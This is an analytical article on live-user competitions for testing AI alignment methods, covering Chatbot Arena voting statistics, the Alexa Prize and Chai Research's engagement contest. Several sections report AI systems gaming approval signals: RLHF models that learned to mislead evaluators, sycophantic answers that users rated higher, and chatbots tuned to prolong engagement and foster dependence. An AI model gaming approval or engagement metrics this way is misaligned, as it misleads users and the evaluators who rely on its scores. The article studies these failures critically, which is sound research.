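# Live-user competitions as a way to test alignment methods

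## What a live-user competition measures

In a live-user competition, AI systems from different entrants serve real users, and an organiser ranks the systems on what those users say or do. Amazon has let users of its Alexa assistant rate chatbots built by university teams. Public voting sites let visitors vote on answers from rival language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have also competed to reorder people's social media feeds. Such contests might be a way to test alignment methods, which are the training, filtering or ranking techniques that developers use to make a system do what people want without harming them.

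The usual alternative is offline evaluation, in which a developer tests the system with fixed prompts, simulated users or paid raters. Offline tests are cheap and repeatable, but Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chatbot Arena* that the questions can leak into training data and rarely capture the open-ended way people use a chatbot. A live contest avoids both problems, but the meaning of a win is less obvious and depends on how the contest works.

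### The parts of a contest

A live-user competition consists of entrants, users, a feedback signal and a ranking rule. The feedback signal is whatever the organiser records from users, such as a vote, a star rating, a retry or time spent. The ranking rule converts that record into an order of entrants.

Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in April 2023, is a live-user competition between language models. Visitors type any prompt they like and get answers from two models, whose names the site hides until after the vote. They vote for the answer they prefer, or for a tie or "both are bad", and a statistical formula turns the votes into a leaderboard. By January 2024 the site had compared more than 50 models, and about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes.

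The idea is older than chatbots. Search engine researchers ran "living labs". *Validating Synthetic Usage Data in Living Lab Environments* (2023) describes how participants in these labs connect experimental systems to a working search service, which logs what its ordinary users do with the results. One such lab, NewsREEL, tested news recommendations from 2014 to 2017.

Live-user competitions are easy to confuse with A/B tests. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) defines an A/B test as one in which a company sends users at random to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Normally one owner builds both versions, picks the measure and has no motive to cheat. In a competition, the entrant wants first place and can pursue it by exploiting any gap between the ranking rule and what the organiser hoped to measure. Some contests still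 assign users at random, as A/B tests do.

In a red-teaming contest, people try to make a model misbehave, and the organiser ranks the attackers. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes how RedTeam Arena ranks its players jointly with the models and the target phrases. Most users of a live-user competition, by contrast, want help with something, so failures appear only as often as ordinary use brings them out, and a rare but terrible failure may never appear.

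### From votes to a score

Where the signal is a pairwise vote, a user's choice between two answers to the same prompt, the standard ranking rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a single score and assumes that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Leaderboards usually report the scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. *ArtifactArena* (2026) gives the formula, here with sA and sB for the scores of systems A and B:

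P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(sA - sB)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is -0.25. Since 10^(-0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, A should win about 64% of the votes between them. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so *ArtifactArena* can centre its scores on 1000 while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) builds its scale around 1500.

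A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, commonly counting a tie as half a win for each side. Chess federations instead adjust ratings after each game. *SciArena* (2025) points out that this method can give different results if the same games arrive in a different order. Chatbot Arena once reported chess-style ratings, then switched to Bradley–Terry, which LMArena's *arena rank* package still implements for the site's leaderboards.

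A single score simplifies a lot. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the rating model predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, whatever the three systems are good at. Real systems have uneven strengths. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on movie recommendations, which correspond to leads of roughly 585 and 23 Elo points. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but the overall gap between two such models clearly depends on how many visitors ask about code and how many ask about films.

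Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, build this into a model of how entrants behave. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as maths, coding and science, and its payoff is its average win rate, weighted by category. The weights act as the organiser's priorities, even when nobody chose them and they only reflect which users took part. In voting and usage data, Raman and colleagues also find that the leading models are getting closer in performance, and ranking closely matched models takes many votes.

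An organiser needs about 4,900 votes to tell a system that truly wins 52% of its votes from one that wins 50%. This assumes 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. Those two choices give a constant of 7.85. The variance of a vote near 50% is 0.25 and the difference to detect is 0.02, so the calculation is 7.85 × 0.25/0.02². A 52% win rate corresponds to a lead of just 14 Elo points.

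Other contests assign each user to one system and compare averages between groups, for example of survey answers or minutes spent. For these, Zhou and colleagues give the number of users per arm (a group that gets the same version) as

n = 2σ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, σ is the standard deviation of the measure, and the two z terms come from the chosen significance and power. At 5% and 80% this reduces to about 15.7/d², with d the difference in standard deviations. (Practitioners often round 15.7 up to 16, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) explains.) A difference of 0.1 standard deviations needs about 1,570 users per arm. A difference of 0.03 needs about 17,400. Because the effect enters as a square, an effect half the size needs four times the users.

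Both rules assume that observations are independent, but repeat sessions from the same user are not. In a worked example from Zhou and colleagues, the standard calculation gives 1,440 sessions per arm. Accounting for the similarity between sessions from the same user raises the requirement to nearly 4,000. A leaderboard that counts every vote from a few enthusiasts as independent evidence will look more certain than it should.

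### Whole systems and alignment methods

Even when votes are plentiful and one entrant clearly leads, users have voted on a whole system: the base model (the network before alignment training), the data that shaped it, the alignment method, the instructions the developer places ahead of each conversation, and the filters on the output.

The alignment method may account for little of a competition's result. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models of four sizes from one family with eight algorithms, keeping the rest of the set-up as constant as possible, and tested them on school maths problems. Model size changed accuracy by about 50 percentage points, the broad type of training by about 10, and the exact loss function (the formula that training minimises) by about 1. The ranking of the algorithms also changed with model size. SimPO, which learns from pairs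 of better and worse answers, scored 16 points below plain imitation of good answers at 1.5 billion parameters and 9 points above it at 7 billion.

These figures do not transfer directly to a live contest, because maths accuracy is very different from user approval and Li did not run the best small-scale method at the largest size. But they make it plausible that an entrant with a larger base model could win with a worse method.

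A win is therefore evidence for an alignment method only if all entrants use the same base model, data and prompts. Offline studies can meet this condition. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares two popular ways of training on people's preferences, using the same base models and data for both. PPO scored higher on average, but it gained 2.3 points on safety and lost 2.5 on truthfulness, so a developer may still have to decide which matters more.

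Contest rules can isolate a method in the same way. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the AlgoPerf competition, in which the organisers fix the models, datasets and hardware. Entrants supply only a training algorithm, through four permitted functions, and the fastest to reach set targets scores best. The contest has no live users, but it shows how far rules can isolate a method and where they fall short. An algorithm called Schedule Free AdamW was submitted twice, with different tuning arrangements. The self-tuning version won its category, but under the other category's rules it would have come eighth, well behind the other version. The competition had measured particular implementations, so the merit of the underlying idea still had to be partly inferred.

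The simplest way to isolate a method's effect with live users is to enter the same system twice, once with the method and once without. *Overview of LiLAS 2021* (2022), a report on a living lab for academic search, gives a small example in which two entries took a similar approach and differed only in a pre-processing step, which brought no benefit. That null result is more informative about the pre-processing step than a first place for the whole system would have been.

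### What users can and cannot see

Even when two entries are perfectly matched, a competition can detect only the differences that affect user feedback. Users can judge some alignment properties much better than others.

Users can tell right away when a response is rude or ignores an instruction. Someone who asked for three sentences and got three pages, for example, knows it before voting. Votes therefore measure properties like these about as directly as one could want.

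People notice a false claim only if they check it. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to re-judge 160 Chatbot Arena comparisons using a search engine, which took three to five minutes each. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Agreement was still fairly high, and they take it as support for the quality of the votes. But few visitors will spend five minutes checking an answer to a question they asked out of curiosity. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became less inclined to verify a response's details once it felt useful.

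Votes can produce a misleading ranking if voters favor answers with citations, even irrelevant ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on chatbots that search the web, then checked in about 800 conversations whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes, and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273). The analysis is correlational, so something else about heavily cited answers may have pleased the voters.

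Sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them, is a worse case because users do notice it and like it. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A contest that counted those ratings would have rewarded sycophancy.

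Dependence emerges only over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions warm and relationship-seeking and others cool and formal. In the first session, users found the warm versions 11 percentage points more engaging, and a vote after one conversation would have recorded only this advantage. By the twentieth session, it had shrunk to 4 points, and users had become sadder about conversations ending. The month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

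Polarisation is even harder to measure through user feedback, since a person whose feelings about the other party shift slightly over half a year has no reason to connect the change with a feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts with surveys spread over months and found an average effect of about 0.03 standard deviations, which feedback buttons under posts could not have detected.

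### What happens when entrants aim at the score

So the feedback signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Using a proxy is mostly harmless until somebody tries to maximise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. Keith Hoskin reworded the point and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The version now known as Goodhart's law is: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

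*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates Goodhart's law with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with skill, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. This is the mildest of the four mechanisms the paper lists, drawing on work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In another, optimisation leads to cases where the old correlation no longer exists. A competition invites the adversarial mechanism, because entrants have their own reasons to widen the gap between proxy and goal.

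*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure becomes useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form. The paper writes the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and examines what happens to G among cases with ever higher M.

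In the benign case where the goal G and the error ξ are independent and normally distributed, and G has three times the variance of ξ, each extra point of the proxy M still brings about three quarters of a point of G. But among the highest scorers, the correlation between M and G fades towards zero. On a leaderboard, the top ten would really be good, but their order within the ten would be very weak evidence of which is better.

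The problem is worse when ξ has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme discrepancies are much more common than in a bell curve. A very high score is then more likely to come from a large discrepancy than from real merit. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi work through, the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. If some trick in a contest, such as flattery, can win far more votes than any honest improvement could, we should expect to find it among the top-ranked entries.

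Training on approval has already produced the pattern on a small scale. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. On programming tasks, the training raised human approval by 14.3% but barely improved correctness. The model had become more convincing, and evaluators' error rate in judging its answers rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

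### Who the users are

The discussion so far has not considered which users take part. A contest measures only some people and sessions, and its results are distorted if these differ from the ones the organiser wants to know about. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it can arise at three points.

What a live-user competition measures depends first on who joins. Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who want to try the newest models. Such people may enjoy a hard logic puzzle more than a patient explanation of a tax form, and a system tuned to please them could serve everyone else less well. An organiser can reweight the votes so that the voters resemble a wider population, but only on traits it has recorded.

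Few of those who join give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users pressed one of them on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Silence is also hard to interpret. In the conversations behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied people often left without comment. A ranking built on volunteered comments could therefore miss most successful conversations.

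The results also depend on which users stay, and this matters most for slow effects that only a long contest can detect. If a bad system drives its unhappiest users away, the ones who remain will make it look better than it is. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, hosted by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, 17,095 people installed the browser extension that reordered their feeds. Stray and colleagues excluded anyone who had not kept the extension for a week and completed at least one survey, which left a sample of 9,386, and 3,739 people answered the last survey. Losses this large could have invalidated the comparison if one algorithm had lost more users than another, but Stray and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference in drop-out between the arms.

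## The Alexa Prize: university chatbots rated by Alexa users

The first large contest of this kind was the Alexa Prize, which Amazon announced in September 2016. From May 2017, users of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, could talk to "socialbots", chatbots that university teams had built for open-ended conversation about topics such as films, sport and politics. Other dialogue contests of the time, such as ConvAI, used typed text. The SocialBot contest ran five times, the last in 2023. Its early bots combined hand-written rules, retrieved text and small neural networks, and few people would build a chatbot that way today, but the organisers' and teams' detailed accounts of how the ratings behaved are still useful.

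### From "let's chat" to a star rating

A session began when someone said "Alexa, let's chat". Alexa played a short message about the contest, explained how to stop, and passed the user to one of the bots at random. Every bot opened with the same greeting and did not name its university. The user could leave at any point. Alexa then asked, "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", took a rating of one to five stars, and invited spoken comments for the team. Amazon had planned to accept only whole numbers, but it added fractions because so many people gave answers like "three and a half", according to its staff's account of the first round, *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018).

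Amazon assigned users at random to anonymous bots, so a famous university gained no advantage from its name. But early in the 2017 round, Amazon sent more users to the better-rated bots so that fewer people would get the worst ones. It equalised the traffic only for the semifinals, when the ratings decided which bots advanced.

The star rating reflects how much a user wants to talk to the bot again. A user could honestly give five stars after hearing something false, or after spending an evening talking to a smart speaker instead of a friend.

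### How users and judges picked the winners

The two bots with the highest average user ratings in the 2017 semifinals became finalists. Amazon picked a third using conversation statistics, a review of the teams' technical papers, and ratings from more than a thousand employees who volunteered as judges. The next year, Amazon again chose two finalists by user ratings and one as a wildcard (Amazon, 2018).

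Users had mostly drawn up the shortlist, but they had no say in the final, where a small panel chose the winner. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. One person talked to the bot while three judges listened, and the conversation ended once a majority of the judges had signalled that it should stop. The judges then rated it from one to five stars.

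The contest grew quickly. The figures for the third round come from *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, and from the winning team's page, Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020).

| Round | Hours of conversation | Average user rating in the semifinals | Winner | Winner's rating in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | over 40,000 | 2.87 | Sounding Board | 3.17 |
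| 2018 | over 60,000 | 3.2 | Gunrock | 3.1 |
| 2019–20 | over 240,000 | 3.47 | Emora | 3.81 |

In 2018 the winner's 3.1 was lower than the average that users had given to all the semifinal bots. This does not mean that a below-average bot won, because judges and users apply different standards. In 2017 the employee judges' ratings were 20% lower than the public's, yet the two groups' rankings of the bots had a correlation of 0.93. The order of the bots was therefore much more trustworthy than the number of stars. (The 15 bots varied a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. It doesn't guarantee agreement about the top two or three.)

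A win was weak evidence for any particular method. After the first round, Ram and colleagues concluded that work on the user experience took the least effort and brought the largest gains, and that teams that had focused on the science were not among users' favourites. By 2023 Amazon had added a separate prize for scientific innovation, which a panel awarded based on papers and presentations. Amazon gave that prize to Stanford and the main one to the University of California, Santa Barbara.

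### The 20-minute goal

Amazon also set a "grand challenge", with a $1 million gift for the winning team's university. The bot had to converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn at least 4 stars out of 5. No team had done this by 2018, and Emora's rating of 3.81 in 2020 was also too low.

Ordinary conversations were far shorter than 20 minutes. At the end of the 2017 semifinals, the median was 1 minute 35 seconds, and only one conversation in ten lasted longer than 5 minutes 43 seconds. Gabriel and colleagues mainly measured length by this 90th percentile, as a proxy for how long a bot could keep a keen user interested. By the end of the third round's semifinals, the 90th percentile had passed 12 minutes.

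A goal like this rewards keeping people talking. Someone who learns what they wanted to know in two minutes has had a good conversation, but it counts as a short one. The star requirement offers some protection, since a bot that merely stalled would annoy people, but it doesn't protect against a bot that people enjoy for longer than is good for them.

In 2017, the first year, some teams added games and quizzes to get longer conversations and higher ratings. Khatri and colleagues traced two spikes in conversation length to these additions, one at the end of the semifinals and one in late September. The organisers told the teams to remove the games each time, and banned games in 2018. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law. Users who enjoyed a quiz had good reason to rate it highly, but Amazon wanted to measure conversation, and its ranking rule also rewarded quizzes.

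Other tactics were harder to ban because they were also ordinary good manners. *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes Alana, a bot that reached the first final. Alana chose among candidate replies with a hand-made scoring formula, which gave extra points to questions to keep the user talking. The Santa Barbara team went further in 2023. Its bot changed the subject when it detected signs of boredom. The team also used reinforcement learning, with the contest's user ratings as the reward, to train a model to pick which of 20 instructions to give the language model next.

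### How noisy the stars were

Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) report in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* that the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, which is large for a scale from 1 to 5. Users also judged the bots by different criteria, so one might give five stars to a funny bot that another found ignorant.

With that much noise, detecting a difference of 0.1 stars takes about 3,500 rated conversations per bot, according to the sample-size formula for comparing averages. Amazon collected hundreds of thousands of ratings, enough to rank whole bots, but individual teams often had far too few to test an improvement. The Alana team replaced its hand-made formula with one trained on user ratings, and the average rose from 3.26 (191 conversations) to 3.28 (272 conversations). Papaioannou and colleagues took this as a sign that training on customer feedback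 improves the system. But if the standard deviation was 1.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, seven times the difference, so the new version could easily have been worse.

The team also complained that the feedback was sparse, because users rated whole conversations rather than individual replies. For training, the team counted every reply in a four- or five-star conversation as good and every reply in a one- or two-star conversation as bad. If a bot gave nine sensible replies and then a stupid one that led the user to rate the conversation one or two stars, all ten replies were counted as bad.

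Many users gave no rating. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023), which describes the last round, reports ratings for 45% of the conversations that lasted over 30 seconds, and for 55% once users could tap a star on a screen. That is far more feedback than Cider Chat's buttons collected, but even the higher rate leaves out nearly half of these conversations, as well as everyone who gave up in the first 30 seconds.

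Rating standards also changed from year to year. In 2018 the organisers dealt with this by sending a little traffic to the previous year's winner, with its data refreshed. All three new finalists beat it, the best by more than 5%. Without such a baseline, a change in average ratings is hard to interpret. In 2023, when the teams had large language models, ratings were lower across the board than in the previous round. Johnston and colleagues think public chatbots had raised people's expectations. That is plausible, but the new models were also slow to answer, and users disliked delays.

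The 2023 organisers called average ratings biased and "very noisy", and supplemented them with a sign test. For any two bots, they took only the users who had rated both and counted how many had rated the first higher. If the bots were equally good, the split should be roughly even. Because each person is compared only with themselves, differences between generous and harsh raters don't affect the result. But the test introduces a new selection effect, because it includes only people who came back.

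### Metrics to supplement the ratings

Venkatesh and colleagues also looked for measures more informative than star ratings. The most useful was the response error rate, the share of replies that annotators marked as incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate after reading hundreds of thousands of exchanges. Across the bots, its correlation with average user ratings was -0.88. The correlation was 0.81 for median conversation length and 0.73 for the number of consecutive turns on one subject. The breadth of a bot's topic vocabulary had almost no correlation with ratings (0.07).

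The combined metric gave each bot a point for every measure on which it came within the margin of error of the two bots that users rated highest. The total had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings, but the illustrative version of the metric includes the average user rating among its ten components, which builds in some agreement. The error rate alone had a stronger correlation with user ratings.

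Predicting the rating of a single conversation was even harder. A model trained on 60,000 conversations reached a correlation of 0.35 with users' ratings. Averaging over thousands of users cancels out most of their individual tastes, so a measure can rank bots well even if it poorly predicts whether a particular person enjoyed a conversation.

These correlations also only show agreement with users' star ratings. Annotators can usefully catch an irrelevant reply that a user forgave, but anyone who selects metrics because they correlate with ratings will tend to discard the ones that detect problems users miss.

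### What users expected

Some of the noise came from people not knowing what a socialbot was for. In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) analysed 8,650 conversations with one of the 2021 finalists. About 65% of users' queries were social, such as asking for the bot's opinion. The rest were functional, such as asking who directed a film, and were associated with higher ratings on average. People may prefer a useful machine, or the bot may have been better at handling factual questions.

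Many users treated the bot as the Alexa assistant they already knew. In 38.9% of conversations, the user called it "Alexa" at least once, typically after an odd reply, even though the bot refused to carry out assistant commands. When it said it had eaten sandwiches that day, one user objected that it was a computer. Soper and colleagues conclude that developers should imitate human conversation less strictly.

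A Carnegie Mellon team found in 2023 that users who opened the socialbot with its proper launch phrase were much less likely to leave early than users who said a general phrase containing a word like "chat". Some users in the second group may not have wanted a socialbot at all, so any bot would have disappointed them.

### The fun-facts test

From 2021 Amazon also ran the TaskBot contest, in which bots guided users through recipes and home repairs. A team from NOVA University Lisbon came second in the first round, according to Amazon's *Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge 2 winner announced*. The team used the contest to test whether users like hearing fun facts while they work. The result shows how easily a live test can make a feature look better than it is.

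Vicente, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) describe the test in *The Wizard of Curiosities*. They assigned users at random to a bot with fun facts or one without. The first bot offered a fact after finishing a step of the task, and the user could accept, decline or ignore it. Users who accepted at least one fact gave an average of 3.94 stars (526 conversations). Those who accepted none gave 3.55 (211 conversations), and users of the bot without facts gave 3.62 (299 conversations).

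It is tempting to compare 3.94 with 3.62 and credit the facts with 0.32 stars. But the people who say yes to a fun fact are disproportionately those already having a nice time. Random assignment made the two whole groups comparable, and the comparison has to keep them whole:

(526 × 3.94 + 211 × 3.55) / 737 ≈ 3.83

The gain is then 0.21 stars, or about 6%, a third less than in the first comparison. The paper's headline improvement of 9.7% is based on the users who accepted. Vicente and colleagues acknowledge a "slight" selection bias, and the correction is possible because they used a group without the feature.

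Even 0.21 may be too high. If these ratings were as variable as the SocialBot ones, the standard error is about 0.10, which puts the effect only about two standard errors from zero. The groups may also differ in how long their conversations lasted. The reported responses to the offer (70% accepted, 18% ignored it, 12% declined) account for everyone in the fun-facts group, which suggests that every conversation counted there had lasted long enough for an offer. Conversations in the other group needed only three turns to be counted.

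The same problem occurs in the SocialBot contest. Iris, a 2018 team, suggested topics to suit each user. Khatri and colleagues cite the result as evidence for personalisation because returning users gave 4.02 stars with the feature and 2.80 without it. However, new users gave 3.22 with it and 3.65 without. Across all users, the average was about 3.33 with personalised topics and 3.46 without. Returning users are likely to be those who enjoyed the bot, and the 2.80 comes from only 52 users.

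### Offensive speech and unsafe replies

In 2017 Amazon used a system separate from the ranking to monitor conversations for profane or offensive replies. If a bot produced one, the system switched it off for at least six hours while the bot's team fixed the problem. Bots also had to steer users away from subjects such as sex.

The Alana team trained one experimental model on Twitter data and found its replies interesting, mostly grammatical and often offensive. Some users would have rated such a bot highly, so star ratings could not have screened out offensive replies. The team switched to cleaner data and never put a model of this type into the live system.

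At the settings Ram and colleagues report, their filters caught 90% of profanity but only 40% of insults. For the 2018 round, Amazon trained a classifier on millions of forum comments. It classified 96% of test utterances correctly, compared with 80.6% for a list of banned words. It could flag the remark that Santa Claus is an elaborate lie, which contains no rude word but could upset a child. By 2023, bots had to pass a certification test on sensitive topics before the public could use them.

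Ratings were more informative about how to respond when the *user* was offensive. A Madrid team suspected that stock refusals made people feel unheard, so it built a module that distinguished several kinds of toxic remark and let users express an opinion without the bot giving its own. Conversations that would trigger the module received an average rating of 3.33 with it and 2.95 without it. This comparison includes all such conversations, not only those where the user welcomed the new behaviour, so it avoids the main flaw of the headline fun-facts result. It still measures whether users liked the response, so safety has to be checked separately.

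Amazon's university competition has since shifted its focus to safety. CTU (2025), the Czech technical university whose team entered every SocialBot round, describes the Nova AI Challenge as the same competition under a new name. In its first year, according to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), five teams built safe coding assistants and five built bots to attack them, and the two sides competed in head-to-head tournaments. A second year was due to run until October 2026.

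## Chai Research's open contest for chatbot models

Amazon limited the Alexa Prize to university teams and banned the games that some of them had used to stretch conversations. Chai Research, a small chatbot company in Palo Alto, opened its contest to anyone who could train a language model, and the company's main goal was for people to spend more time on its app. (It is separate from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which hosted the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.)

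On the Chai app, users chat with characters such as friends, mentors, therapists and romantic partners. Users create characters by choosing a name and picture and writing a short description. A language model writes the replies, and contest entrants competed to supply that model.

### From a 30-day test to a three-hour ranking

Chai Research launched the contest platform on 4 April 2023, according to its white paper *CHAIVERSE* (2024). The company first called the contest Guanaco and later Chaiverse, and advertised a $1 million Chai Prize.

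In Chai Research's *Chai Prize*, one of the company's engineers describes a model's route through the system. An entrant took an existing open model, usually one of Meta's Llama models, fine-tuned it (trained it further on data they chose), and submitted it with a single command. Chai's servers checked that the model worked and replied quickly enough, then offered it to users, and the first feedback was due within about five minutes. Only users who had switched on a "beta mode" and agreed to share their conversations talked to these models. When they left a conversation, or after a certain number of messages, the app asked for a thumbs-up rating and a written comment. People willing to share their conversations may want different things from a companion bot than people who aren't, so this rule could introduce a selection effect.

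By early 2025 the contest ranked models by pairwise votes and Elo scores. William Beauchamp, the company's founder, explained the system in the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. He said at one point that each model went to 5,000 users, and at another that an accurate ranking took about 5,000 completions (individual replies). The second could be a much smaller test, because one user can judge many replies. Still, 5,000 independent votes are about enough to tell a 52% win rate from 50%.

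Before it used votes, the company assigned groups of new users to different models and waited 30 days to see how many people came back. Votes cut the wait to about three hours, and the company went from testing around three models a week to at least 100. But a three-hour test can't measure how many users return after a month, so it can replace the slower test only if votes predict retention. Beauchamp gave no figures for that.

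Fast feedback also makes it easier to climb the ranking by trial and error. Beauchamp said that entrants' first models nearly always scored badly, and that a score alone was enough for people to keep trying ideas until one worked. Some of that apparent progress will be luck. With 5,000 independent votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 5 Elo points. If 100 equally good models enter in a week, the luckiest will typically score about 12 points too high.

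Other gains are real but shallow. Beauchamp said he could make any model "20% funnier" by training it to swear. Flattery can also win approval, as it did with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Chai Research has used separate safety tests to catch such problems, but Beauchamp said the company could stop using a test within a month, once its models passed it. That seems premature in an open contest, because later entries may fail the same test in new ways.

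Chai had paid out more than $100,000 by the time of the interview. According to Beauchamp, the money let people afford more computing power but didn't make them submit more often. Past winners could therefore return with larger models, regardless of how good their methods were.

It is unclear whether the contest is still running. In April 2026, the download page for *Chaiverse*, the contest's software, still carried an invitation to submit models for a share of the $1 million. But the page shows no upload date, and Chai Research does not appear to have published a leaderboard or winners for 2026, so the invitation may be out of date.

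### Engagement and "alignment"

Beauchamp's first bots offered news and recipes, and nobody wanted them. Then his sister built a therapist bot, and the next day he found 20 active users who had spent an average of 20 minutes on the app. From the time they spent, he concluded that people wanted conversation for its own sake.

The white paper calls user engagement the company's "north-star metric" and calculates it from screen time on the app. Screen time is a noisy way to compare models because a redesign of the app can also change it, so the company also uses three signals for individual messages: whether the user asked for a different reply (a retry), how many stars the user gave, and how long the conversation lasted afterwards. A model can learn from a weighted sum of the three, but the white paper leaves open which weights are best and whether these signals are enough.

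All three are ambiguous. A user may retry a good reply just to see the alternatives, or keep typing to correct the bot's misunderstanding.

Chai Research also defines alignment in its own way, by asking "Does the AI respect the user's intent?" *Introducing: Chaiverse-v0.0.1 65B*, which announces a model built from contest entries, lists alignment, intelligence and creativity as the three criteria for choosing among the more than 7,000 models the company had tried on users. The new model scored 55% higher on alignment than its predecessor, but the company does not explain how it measured this.

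Alignment includes respecting a user's intent, and a companion chatbot that interrupts a horror story to lecture its author fails to do that. But a system can do what a person asks and still harm that person or someone else. The definition also doesn't settle which intent counts. A user may intend to be asleep by midnight but want one more message at 11:55, and the app records the extra message but not the planned bedtime.

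### Training a system to keep people talking

Experiments on the Chai app provide the most detailed evidence of what happens when a company optimises these signals. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

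They then added a reward model, a second, smaller network that uses the recent conversation to estimate the probability that the user will find a possible reply engaging. At each turn the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest estimate. This technique, called best-of-N selection (here N = 4), leaves the chatbot unchanged.

A reward model needs examples labelled good or bad. Paying people to label them would have been slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues derived labels from user behaviour in a set of 50 million partial conversations. They tried three rules:

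- **Continuation:** a reply is good if the user sends at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, the last two replies of every conversation count as bad and all earlier ones as good.
- **Retry:** a reply is bad if the user asked for another version, and good otherwise.
- **Stars:** a reply is good if its rating reaches a chosen threshold. The app requested ratings for 5% of replies.

The continuation rule is crude, since people also stop talking for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as dinner being ready. Random errors like this mostly cancel out over millions of examples, but systematic errors do not. For example, if replies that suggest getting some sleep or phoning a friend tend to end conversations, the reward model will learn to score them lower.

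To measure conversation length, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the reward model and usually followed them for twelve hours. To measure retention, they split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days.

A reward model trained on 12 million examples of continuation increased the average conversation length by about 51%. (The paper's abstract mentions gains of up to 70%, but the largest in its results is 54%, and that one also involved a different chatbot.) Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added only 5. Choosing among 16 candidates instead of 4 lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but required four times the computation. One extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a slow model would be at a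 disadvantage in a live contest even if its replies were better.

The 30-day test compared reward models trained on different labels:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

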